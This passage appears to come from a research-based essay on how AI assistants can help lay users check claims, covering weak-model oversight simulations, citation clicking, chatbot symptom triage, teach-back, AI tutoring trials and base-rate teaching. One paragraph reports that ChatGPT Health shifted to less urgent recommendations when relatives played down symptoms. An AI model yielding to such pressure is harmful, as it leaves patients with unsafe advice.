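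Nobody has tested this procedure on people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, without the prescribed checks or the threshold. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15 per cent of its wrong ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 25 per cent of the correct answers and 32 per cent of the wrong ones. They suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to question the parts that mattered. A lay user who only asks follow-up questions could have the same problem.

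### Ten games with a hundred doors

Sometimes an assistant can find a quicker test by changing the example. Someone who thinks switching makes no difference in the Monty Hall game could play it repeatedly, but the evidence would build up slowly. Winning seven times in ten switches, a typical result, is only about 2.2 times as likely if switching wins two-thirds of the time as it is if switching wins half the time.

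With 100 doors, the difference shows much sooner. The player picks one door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens 98 others with goats behind them. The player's first pick is right one time in 100, so switching wins the other 99 times. If the user plays ten games, switches every time and wins them all:

P(ten wins, given that switching wins 99% of the time) ÷ P(ten wins, given that it wins 50% of the time) = 0.99¹⁰ ÷ 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 926

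Suppose a user considers only two possibilities, that the chances are even or that switching wins 99 per cent of the time. If they began 99 per cent sure of the first, they should now be about 90 per cent sure of the second. With three doors, it would take about 120 games, on average, to provide as much evidence.

Even if switching wins 99 per cent of the time, it loses at least once in about 10 per cent of ten-game sessions, so a single loss need not end the test. Nine wins and one loss are still about nine times more likely if switching wins 99 per cent of the time than if it wins half the time. Zhang and colleagues' rule would reject the claim after that loss, so comparing likelihoods makes better use of the results when a true claim can occasionally fail.

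The user should play with a friend, using 100 numbered slips of paper, and the friend should write down the winning number before each game. If the assistant hosted instead, the user could not see whether it had chosen the winning number in advance. If it only reported the results of a simulation, the user would again have to take its word.

Some users will accept the result but deny that it applies to three doors. The assistant can then reduce the number gradually. Switching wins 90 per cent of games with ten doors, 80 per cent with five and 75 per cent with four, as long as the host always leaves one other door shut. The user would have to explain why the advantage should vanish at three. This step needs no further games, but the user does have to follow an argument.

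### When there is no cheap check

Historians disagree about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet Union's entry into the war did more to make Japan surrender in August 1945, and no random test would catch a wrong answer to that question half the time. Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgements like this from their guarantees. They also point out that checking what a source contains does not show that the source is right.

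The assistant can still separate the parts a user can check from the judgement that connects them. In an argument about why Japan surrendered in 1945, for example, the user can look up two statements by Emperor Hirohito. His broadcast of 15 August refers to a new and cruel bomb, while his message to the armed forces two days later mentions the Soviet attack but not the bomb. Citing only one would mislead the user, even though the source is genuine, so the assistant should cite both and explain why it thinks one cause mattered more.

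It can also say what each view predicts. If the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August was decisive, records of the Japanese leaders' discussions should show them moving towards surrender before the Soviet attack on 9 August. The user may be unable to read those records but can look up what people who have read them say. It also helps to name the right kind of expert, because a historian who reads Japanese and has worked on the wartime government's papers is a much better person to ask than a historian chosen at random.

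In medicine, a prediction may be about the user's own future. Suppose a user is deciding whether to have surgery on a slipped disc now or wait, and the assistant favours waiting. It can say how soon it expects the pain to ease and what would change its mind. The outcome may still be weak evidence. If improvement has an 80 per cent chance on the assistant's view and a 50 per cent chance on the opposing view, then improvement multiplies the odds that the assistant is right by only 1.6. A doctor may also have good reason not to wait for the result. The assistant could suggest a second opinion from a spinal specialist who does not earn more by operating, which addresses the conflict of interest Goldman warns about.

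### Do people open the sources?

Citations are the most common check that assistants offer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the links at random from other people's questions. Random links raised trust less than relevant ones did, and five citations raised it no more than one.

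Participants inspected the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, about 10 per cent. Inspecting meant hovering over a link to see its address, so they may have read the sources for even fewer answers. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they inspected, either because inspecting may have given them a reason for doubt or because they may have already doubted the answer.

Other studies also found that people seldom click on cited sources. In a user study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found a click rate of about 12 per cent for ChatGPT, the highest of the assistants it compared, though people were mostly satisfied with the answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) tracked people's ordinary browsing and found that they clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary in 1 per cent of visits to pages with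 a summary.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) analysed browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People went on to an outside website from 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1 per cent of Google searches. Over the ten months, 74 per cent of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it. The ChatGPT figures understate people's willingness to check, because some sessions had no sources to open, such as those in which ChatGPT answered without searching the web or helped with a letter.

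People report checking more often than this. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes a survey in which 4 per cent of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news story. That is roughly four in ten of those who used chatbots for news, since only about 9 per cent did. These users were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they clicked to verify something. News readers may be unusually careful, but people also tend to overstate good habits.

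If readers rarely open the sources, citations do little to protect them. Suppose that opening the source would expose 80 per cent of false claims, and that readers open it for one answer in ten. They would catch only 8 per cent of the false claims, while the presence of a link would make all the false claims more believable.

Telling users how confident the assistant is may not solve this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with various confidence labels or sources. The labels and sources slightly changed people's first impressions of the answers, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether an answer was right. In interviews beforehand, some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the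 chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Users who do check an answer can stop too soon. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants often treated one source that agreed with the chatbot as sufficient, and some went back to the same chatbot to verify its answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers together with the users' next messages. Both checking and challenging were more common after answers that named their sources, but this does not show that naming sources caused either. The messages also would not show whether a user had opened a link without mentioning it.

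An assistant can make checking easier by quoting the decisive sentence beside the claim, so the user has less to look for. In an earlier experiment, when the documents were on the same screen as the verdict, most people opened them. A developer can also have a second model open each cited page and confirm that it contains the quoted words. This second model could be much weaker than the one that wrote the answer.

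## Members of the public asking chatbots about symptoms

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32 per cent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41 per cent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider. These users can feel their symptoms, so they have much of the evidence, but they may not know which symptoms matter.

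*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether chatbots help members of the public who ask about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema, and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action for each. The five options were self-care, a routine appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have.

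The 1,298 participants, all UK residents, imagined being the patient, chose an action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

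### Where the right answer got lost

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the models and the people using them were right. An answer counted as right if it named at least one condition from the doctors' list.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
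| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant picks the right action | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbots could identify the relevant conditions but mentioned them less often in conversation, and participants then left many of the mentioned conditions out of their answers. Even if every right answer came from the chatbot, only about half of the people who saw a relevant condition named it.

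Chatbot users and the control group did about equally well at choosing what action to take. The models were a large part of the problem. They picked the right action only 56 per cent of the time on average, so even a user who understood and followed their advice perfectly would often have been wrong.

The participants were not ill. Real patients might read more carefully, or less carefully if they were frightened and exhausted. The models also had an easier task when working alone, because they received the whole scenario in the doctors' words. Participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had done no better.

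### Missing facts and crowded replies

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One user with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. A doctor would have asked for all three details. The researchers did not count how often a chatbot failed to ask a necessary question.

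Two other users described symptoms of a bleed on the brain to GPT-4o: a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. It might have avoided the mistake by asking how the headache began, though a severe headache with a stiff neck is a warning sign however it begins.

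Some users asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the chatbot was likely to discuss. The chatbots also made mistakes. One recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency line.

Users then had to choose among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. Random picks from the chatbots' suggestions would have been correct about 34 per cent of the time, so the users' own judgement added very little.

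A reply can contain the right answer without giving the user a correct belief. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a sudden headache that it could be tension, migraine or, rarely, bleeding on the brain, and that they should rest but call an ambulance if the pain came on suddenly. An examiner would find the right answer there, but a user who already blames stress will pick out tension and the advice to rest. To reach the right conclusion, they have to read as far as the warning, recognise that it describes them and give it more weight than the rest of the reply. Doctors have a similar problem. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research showing that patients leave emergency departments with a poor grasp of what staff have told them.

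An assistant should put one recommendation first and say which possibility it depends on. It should also avoid jargon, including familiar words with a special medical meaning. To a doctor, an "acute" illness starts quickly, but many patients take the word to mean severe. Even with plain wording, users may not know which facts about their own body matter, so the assistant also has to ask about them.

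### Asking before advising

Doctors usually take a history before they give advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted in 66 cases. Chatbots often leave the patient to decide what to report. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), an interview study with 15 people, some users worried about whether they had described their symptoms well enough, and a few looked up the right terms before asking.

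In July 2026 Hua and colleagues sent ChatGPT the message "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". It suggested sips of water and bland food, listed some warning signs, and asked about other medical conditions only at the end. A patient who stopped reading before that question would never have mentioned having diabetes and missing an insulin injection, which makes vomiting far more dangerous.

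The researchers then ran four scripted cases on three current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, giving 12 combinations. In nine, the model's first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency, none gave home-care advice first, but only one of the three asked the decisive question, about long-term illness or medication, after the first message about vomiting. Without the instruction, the models were most cautious when the patient's opening message was "chest hurt" and did worse when the opening sounded harmless.

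Asking questions first also helped with real patients. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked questions to draw out more information. Some participants later reported a clinician's diagnosis, which the researchers compared with the chatbot's five leading diagnoses. The chatbot's five included the reported diagnosis 77.5 per cent of the time in the two versions based on standard medical questions, and 72.1 per cent of the time in the two that chose their own questions. All four did significantly better than the version that let users lead.

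Google's AMIE, a medical chatbot, goes further by summarising what the patient has said, inviting corrections and checking at the end that the patient has understood. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried it with 100 patients before their appointments at a Boston clinic. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of cases. However, clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, a doctor watched every conversation and corrected errors afterwards, and the study had no comparison group.

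It is unclear whether the gap that Bean and colleagues found has narrowed. These studies suggest that newer systems can get more of the necessary facts from patients if developers make the systems ask. But the studies measured the chatbots' diagnoses, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 2024 experiment that measures what users of the latest models believe and decide. Syfrah reproduces the registration of a trial that compares laypeople using DeepSeek with others using a search engine. That trial could supply part of the answer.

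There is also evidence that chatbots still give poor advice about how urgently someone needs care. *CARE-Bench* cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended too little care in 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 per cent of cases suitable for home care. The test used fixed answer options and discouraged clarifying questions, so ordinary conversations might go better. Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on Bean and colleagues' study, says in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". That was a fair conclusion about the three models in the experiment, but for the latest models the missing evidence mostly concerns the patient's side of the conversation.

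### Having the patient explain it back

Doctors and nurses can use a method called teach-back to find out what a patient has understood. They ask the patient to restate the advice in their own words, then correct any mistakes and ask again. They present this as a check on how well they explained the advice, so that the patient doesn't feel tested.

In the systematic review *Teach-back*, 95 per cent of the studies reported that the method was effective. Most compared it with ordinary patient education. The studies were of moderate quality and generally measured learning immediately afterwards, so they provide little evidence of what patients remember weeks later.

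The effect of teach-back on health is less certain. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* describes a heart-failure programme in which the share of patients readmitted within 30 days fell from 27.0 to 10.2 per cent. The programme also involved several professions and other changes, any of which could have helped. Understanding the advice is only one of the things that keep a patient with heart failure out of hospital, and the same review reports a study by White and colleagues in which patients who answered teach-back questions correctly in hospital were not significantly less likely to be readmitted.

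Clinicians also use teach-back less than they think. In a 2019 study described in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, trainee doctors believed they used it 60 per cent of the time but actually used it 2.5 per cent of the time. After training, they used it 53 per cent of the time. A developer who instructs an assistant to check understanding should count how often it does so in real conversations.

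To check that patients understand advice, a clinic can have them restate it from memory, but chat users can copy it from the screen. A chatbot could instead ask them to apply the advice, with a question such as "If you still can't keep water down at midnight, what will you do?" The Monty Hall question about a host who opens a door at random tests understanding in the same way. A user who understood bad advice would also pass this check, so a correct answer shows that the user understood the assistant, not that the assistant is right.

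### When there is no time to teach

Suppose the patient with food poisoning replies that they have diabetes, skipped an insulin injection, keep vomiting, have stomach pain and are breathing strangely. They add, "It's only food poisoning. I'm going to sleep it off." They may have diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the body burn fat so fast that acid builds up in the blood. The condition can become life-threatening within hours.

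The assistant should disagree plainly and at once with a patient who thinks it is safe to sleep. Teaching the patient why it isn't would mean explaining what insulin does, why the body still needs it when someone isn't eating, and how acid affects breathing, but the patient is ill and wants to stop typing. If one in five such users gives up after each message, only 41 per cent will see an instruction that arrives in the fifth. More questions would also waste time, since nothing the patient could say about last night's dinner would make sleeping safe.

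| Part of the reply | Example |
|---|---|
| The action | "Please don't go to sleep. You need emergency care now." |
| The reason | "Vomiting, missed insulin and strange breathing can mean that acid is building up in your blood, which can kill you without treatment." |
| The degree of certainty | "I can't tell whether you have this, and it could be food poisoning. I'm very sure it isn't safe to wait and see." |
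| Where to go | "Call 999, or 911 in the US. Tell them you have diabetes, missed your insulin, keep vomiting and are breathing strangely." |

The assistant expresses two different degrees of certainty here because it can be unsure of the diagnosis and sure of the action. Let p be the chance of ketoacidosis, C the cost of an unnecessary trip to hospital and L the harm of staying at home with the condition. Going is the better choice when:

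p > C ÷ (C + L)

If staying at home with ketoacidosis would be 200 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, the patient should go whenever the chance of ketoacidosis is above about 0.5 per cent. A patient who is 95 per cent sure that it is food poisoning still leaves a 5 per cent chance of something else, which is ten times the threshold. The assistant therefore doesn't need to settle whether it is food poisoning, and the patient can go to hospital without admitting to being wrong.

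The same formula does not justify sending everyone to hospital. For most headaches, the chance of an emergency is far below any sensible threshold, and unnecessary visits take up staff whom other patients need. An assistant that warns users too often may also teach them to ignore its warnings.

Current models usually object to a dangerous plan once the patient has stated it. In Hua and colleagues' scripted cases, they did so in eight of nine conversations without any special instruction. They may be easier to sway when someone only plays down the symptoms. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, the odds of a changed recommendation in borderline cases were nearly 12 times as high when family or friends played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 4 to 37. As with the novice programmers,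 the assistant should trust a relative's observations, such as normal breathing, more than their conclusion that it is probably nothing.

If the patient still refuses to go, the assistant can repeat its recommendation and ask what is stopping them. They may be worried about the bill or have nobody to look after their children, and more evidence about ketoacidosis would not help with either. The assistant should also urge them to tell someone nearby straight away, because ketoacidosis can make a patient too confused or drowsy to call an ambulance.

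## AI tutors that explain and AI tutors that answer

The patient with diabetes had no time for a lesson, but most people who disagree with an assistant are in no danger, so it can teach them what they need to know to follow its argument. This takes longer than giving a plain answer, and the main reason to spend the extra time is that they may judge better afterwards. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from education, where researchers can test students after taking the AI away.

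### Better practice and worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and they then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

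The classes differed only in how they practiced. The control group used textbooks and notes. A second group could also ask a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third could ask a tutor version of the same model that gave hints. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, gives the control group's average scores and the estimated effect of each chatbot. This table combines them.

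| Score out of 100 | Books and notes | Plain chatbot | Tutor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Compared with the control group, practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the plain chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the tutor. On the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the control group, and the tutor group scored about the same. The true loss for the plain chatbot group could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 points.

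The plain chatbot solved only 51 per cent of the practice problems correctly when the researchers tested it, but misleading reasoning doesn't seem to explain the harm it did. Students did no worse than expected on exam problems that matched the practice problems it tended to reason badly about. Its errors did lower their practice scores, and arithmetic slips, which students should have been able to catch, lowered them about as much as faulty reasoning did. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying. Their most common message was "What is the answer?" Today's models would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, but students could copy from them just as easily.

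The tutor version was told to ask for the student's own work first, point out any mistake and reveal at most the next step. For a problem about parallel lines, for example, it was supposed to first ask what the student knew about the lines' slopes. It also had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of hints from the benefit of an answer key, which an assistant in an ordinary chat does not have.

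Students misjudged what they had learned. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts current assistants with a good mentor, who puts a learner's growth ahead of immediate results.

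### Correcting one headline at a time

School exams test whether students can solve problems. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, measured something closer to the needs of a lay user, which is whether people can tell true claims from false ones once the AI has gone. Their 67 participants completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session they did the following:

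1. They judged four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fabricated.
2. They discussed each one with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which searched the web and argued for the correct verdict.
3. They judged the same four again.
4. They judged new items without the chatbot.

Accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points between the first and third steps. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of this drop came from people increasingly accepting fabricated items as real.

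The evidence that the chatbot damaged people's judgement is weak. The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so boredom, tiredness or harder items in the later sessions could explain the fall. Accuracy at the start of each session, when participants were fresh, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, and that could be chance. There is better evidence that three sessions of correct, well-argued verdicts did not make people any better at judging for themselves.

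One likely reason is that the evidence against a false claim often applies only to that claim. One fabricated item showed violent clashes in San Francisco over same-sex marriage. A chatbot can search for reports of the clashes, find none and convince the user that the item is fake, but the search results don't help the user judge the next headline. The user needs a method for that, such as looking for other reports of the same event or checking a picture for inconsistent shadows.

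People also learn a method by using it, but here the chatbot did most of the checking. One participant said it had checked the stories across several sources, which left the participant "fairly passive". Eighteen of the 67 participants started out sceptical and became more confident in the AI, and some said it had taught them to spot false information.

People whose chatbot asked guiding questions were better at detecting fabricated items afterwards, though not while the chatbot was helping. Rani and colleagues compared many conversational strategies, so a few correlations like this one would appear by chance. They also found that people who had been asked how confident they were did worse afterwards. If that result holds up, a question helps only if it directs the user towards something they can check.

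### What 52 stronger studies found

Neither experiment settles whether AI can teach, and the wider literature is not always reliable. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit that found serious flaws in research combining the results of many studies of AI in education. A Stanford team wrote a stricter review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), which Schwartz (2026) covered for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* The review draws on a collection of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 met the team's standard for testing cause and effect.

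In their review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues conclude that AI looks more promising when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently. The table shows how much the results vary.

| Students | Comparison | Result on a later test |
|---|---|---|
| 85 Brazilian undergraduates | ChatGPT without guidance, or traditional resources | Lower scores with ChatGPT after 45 days |
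| 211 US undergraduates | Generative AI or traditional resources for an unfamiliar topic | Higher knowledge scores with AI, immediately and a week later |
| 6,997 US pupils in grades 6–8 | Maths practice with or without an AI tutor | No overall difference |
| 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone | Lessons using Gemini's guided learning, or standard lessons | Higher scores with Gemini |
| 199 US college students | Answer and explanation at once, or hints first | Higher scores with the immediate answer |

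*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) covers 211 undergraduates. Learning gains lasted better among those who mainly used AI for explanations than among those who had it draft their essays. But the students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with US pupils. The tutor slowed pupils down, so they completed fewer questions. It showed signs of helping only when the software also required three correct answers in a row before a pupil could move on, and then only on one exercise they had practised. In Sierra Leone, the gain was 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Teachers there set the objectives and led class discussions, so the AI was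 only part of what changed.

Cao and colleagues' experiment with 199 college students seems to contradict the one in Turkey. Students who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation learned more than those who had to work through encouragement and hints. This may be because Cao's students were getting feedback on tasks they had attempted, while the Turkish students could request an answer before trying. But in another experiment that Walker and colleagues include, requiring students to attempt a task before using AI did not significantly improve their learning. The explanation may matter more. In a study of 122 high-school students in Belgium and Spain, a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step improved performance more than one that gave only the solution.

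### A supervised tutor in five UK schools

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a company that runs a maths platform for schools, reports one of the more encouraging trials. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini with extra training for teaching. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15. Students who got the first question on a topic wrong either received a prewritten hint or chatted with a tutor. The tutor was either a person working alone or a person supervising LearnLM, and the supervisor could edit or replace every message before the student saw it.

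| Percentage correct | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

LearnLM's advantage over the written hint shrank from about 28 points on the original question to 10 on the next topic. Testing students on the same question right after the help can therefore make a tutor look much better at teaching than it is.

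The 5.5-point difference between LearnLM and the human tutors is less certain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points in the human tutors' favour to 12.4 in LearnLM's. Supervisors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages with at most a tiny change and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. But they substantially rewrote some of the rest, so the trial does not show how LearnLM would do without supervision.

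LearnLM also had help finding out why a student was mistaken, which is the hardest part of correcting someone. Eedi writes its wrong answer options to match particular misconceptions, so when a student chose one, the platform could give LearnLM the likely misconception. In an ordinary chat, the assistant has to infer it from what the user writes.

### Finding the missing step in a medical test

An assistant can find out what background the user is missing, teach just enough to fill the gap, test whether the user can apply it, and then return to the original claim.

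In an example with invented figures, a user who has tested positive for a disease writes, "The test is 90 per cent accurate, so there's a 90 per cent chance I have it." One in 100 people like this user has the disease. The test gives the right result for 90 per cent of people who have it and 90 per cent of people who don't.

The user is ignoring the base rate, which is how common the disease is among people like them. The assistant doesn't yet know how much explanation of probability the user needs, so it would do better to start by asking than by lecturing. It could ask, "Suppose 1,000 people like you take the test and 10 of them have the disease. How many of the 1,000 would test positive?"

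| User's answer | What is probably missing | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Nine" | Healthy people can test positive too | Ask how many of the other 990 get a wrong result |
| "About 900" | What "90 per cent accurate" means | Explain that the test is right for nine in ten healthy people as well |
| "About 108" | Only the final comparison | Ask how many of those 108 have the disease |
| "Why only 10?" | Perhaps nothing | Give the source of the figure and ask why the user took the test |

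Suppose the user says nine. They have correctly counted the sick people who test positive and forgotten everyone else. The test is wrong for one healthy person in ten, so 99 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. That makes 108 positive results, of which nine are correct:

9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 8.3 per cent, or 1 in 12

The user only had to count and divide once. Multiplying odds of 1 to 99 by a likelihood ratio of 9 gives the same answer, odds of 9 to 99.

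The assistant can test the user's understanding by changing the base rate. In a specialist clinic, 200 of every 1,000 people tested might have the disease. The test would correctly identify 180 of those 200 and wrongly flag 80 of the 800 healthy people, so a positive result would be right 69 per cent of the time. A user who has only learned the slogan that positive tests are usually wrong will expect a low figure here too. If they get it wrong, the assistant can go over what they missed.

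Then the assistant returns to the user's own result. If they took the test because they had symptoms, 1 in 100 is too low a starting point, and they may be more like the patients in the clinic. If it was routine screening, their chance is about 1 in 12. That is much less than 90 per cent but over eight times what it was before the test, so they still need a follow-up. A second positive result would raise the chance to 45 per cent if the two tests' errors were independent.

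The user can now check the assistant's calculation and would notice if another adviser made the same mistake they first made. They can apply the same reasoning to a workplace drug test or a bank's fraud alert. They still can't tell whether one person in 100 really has the disease, or whether the test is as accurate as the assistant claims. But they now have to trust the assistant only on these few figures, and it can cite sources for them.

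Researchers have not tested this exact procedure, but there is some evidence that matching the next step to the learner helps. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes an experiment in which two groups used the same AI tutor. One group worked through problems from easy to hard. For the other group, an algorithm chose the difficulty based on each student's performance and conversations with the tutor. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam, which would move an average student to about the 56th percentile.

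### How developers train and score teaching

The simplest way to make a model teach is to instruct it to, as Bastani and colleagues did. Instructions work immediately but require good material for each problem.

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as conversations in which skilled tutors ask about a mistake before correcting it. The model then learns to write the kind of message a tutor would send next. Developers can then have people compare possible replies, as in RLHF. Google produced LearnLM by fine-tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash and has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into the main Gemini models.

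Comparing replies is difficult because learners are poor judges of what teaches them. In an English study that Walker and colleagues summarise, 344 pupils studied texts by taking notes, using a chatbot or doing both. They preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least. Cao's students found hints more encouraging than immediate answers but learned less from the hints. Rewarding either preference would train a model to teach worse. Teachers are probably better raters, and the LearnLM supervisors' edits are a detailed record of what experts would change. But teachers also judge a message before anyone knows what the student learned from it.

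A more direct score is how students perform later on their own:

learning gain = unaided score after using the tutor − unaided score after using ordinary materials

On this measure, the Turkish tutor version scored −0.4 points and the plain chatbot −5.4, although both had greatly improved practice scores. The test should use new problems and come after a delay. That makes it slow and expensive to use as a training reward, and it is hard to tell from a single exam mark which of the tutor's many messages helped.

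In a Spanish experiment with 105 university students, a system used reinforcement learning to control when one group could consult a chatbot during reading tasks. That group scored higher afterwards than students with unrestricted access, but not significantly higher than students with no chatbot. Without the no-chatbot group, the system would have looked like a clear success.

To test whether an assistant leaves users better able to judge claims, researchers could show them new claims on the same subject after the lesson, some true and some false, and subtract the share of false claims they accept from the share of true claims they accept. Users who have merely become suspicious will reject both kinds, so their score won't improve. Rani and colleagues' final step comes close to this test, but most of the trials in the Stanford review tested knowledge or task performance instead.

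### Lessons nobody asked for

People who ask an assistant a question usually want an answer. An unrequested lesson can be condescending because it presumes that they are ignorant, and it takes up time they may have wanted for something else. The LearnLM trial shows how this can happen even when the teaching is sound. Of the changes supervisors made to LearnLM's messages, 44.3 per cent adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating the student. One tutor said that LearnLM would ask students to explain an answer they had already got right, and that a typical reply was "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" An adult asking about a test result is likely to have less patience than these schoolchildren had in a maths lesson.

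It is also unclear whether students learn more when an AI tutor offers help unasked. In an experiment with 90 programming students in the United States, an AI tutor that stepped in when a student seemed to be struggling did no better than one that waited until the student asked.

The best reply is that the assistant can teach without imposing a lesson or delaying the answer. It can tell the user that their chance is probably nearer 1 in 12 than 90 per cent and offer to show why with a two-minute example. The diagnostic question also lets users who know more than the assistant assumed, such as someone who answers "about 108", skip most of the lesson. An assistant that never offers an explanation may also be condescending, if it has decided that the user could not follow one.

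Whether to accept depends on things the user knows better than the assistant. A lesson is worth the time when:

number of future uses × improvement in the chance of judging correctly × value of judging correctly > time the lesson takes

Suppose a lesson on base rates takes ten minutes and the user would give up half an hour to avoid misreading one test result. If the lesson raises their chance of reading a result correctly from 30 to 80 per cent, it is worth 15 minutes to them per result, so a single result justifies the time. If it raises the chance by only 10 percentage points, it is worth three minutes per result, and they would need to read four results to justify the lesson. Someone who manages a chronic illness may read dozens of test results and should probably accept. A user who will never take another test can reasonably decline, provided the assistant has told them the answer, how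 sure it is and where the 1-in-100 figure comes from.

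## OpenAI's written rules on disagreement and how they are tested

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which contains many of its rules for how its models should behave. The first version appeared in May 2024, and OpenAI has since changed what it asks of a model that thinks the user is wrong.

### From not changing minds to seeking the truth

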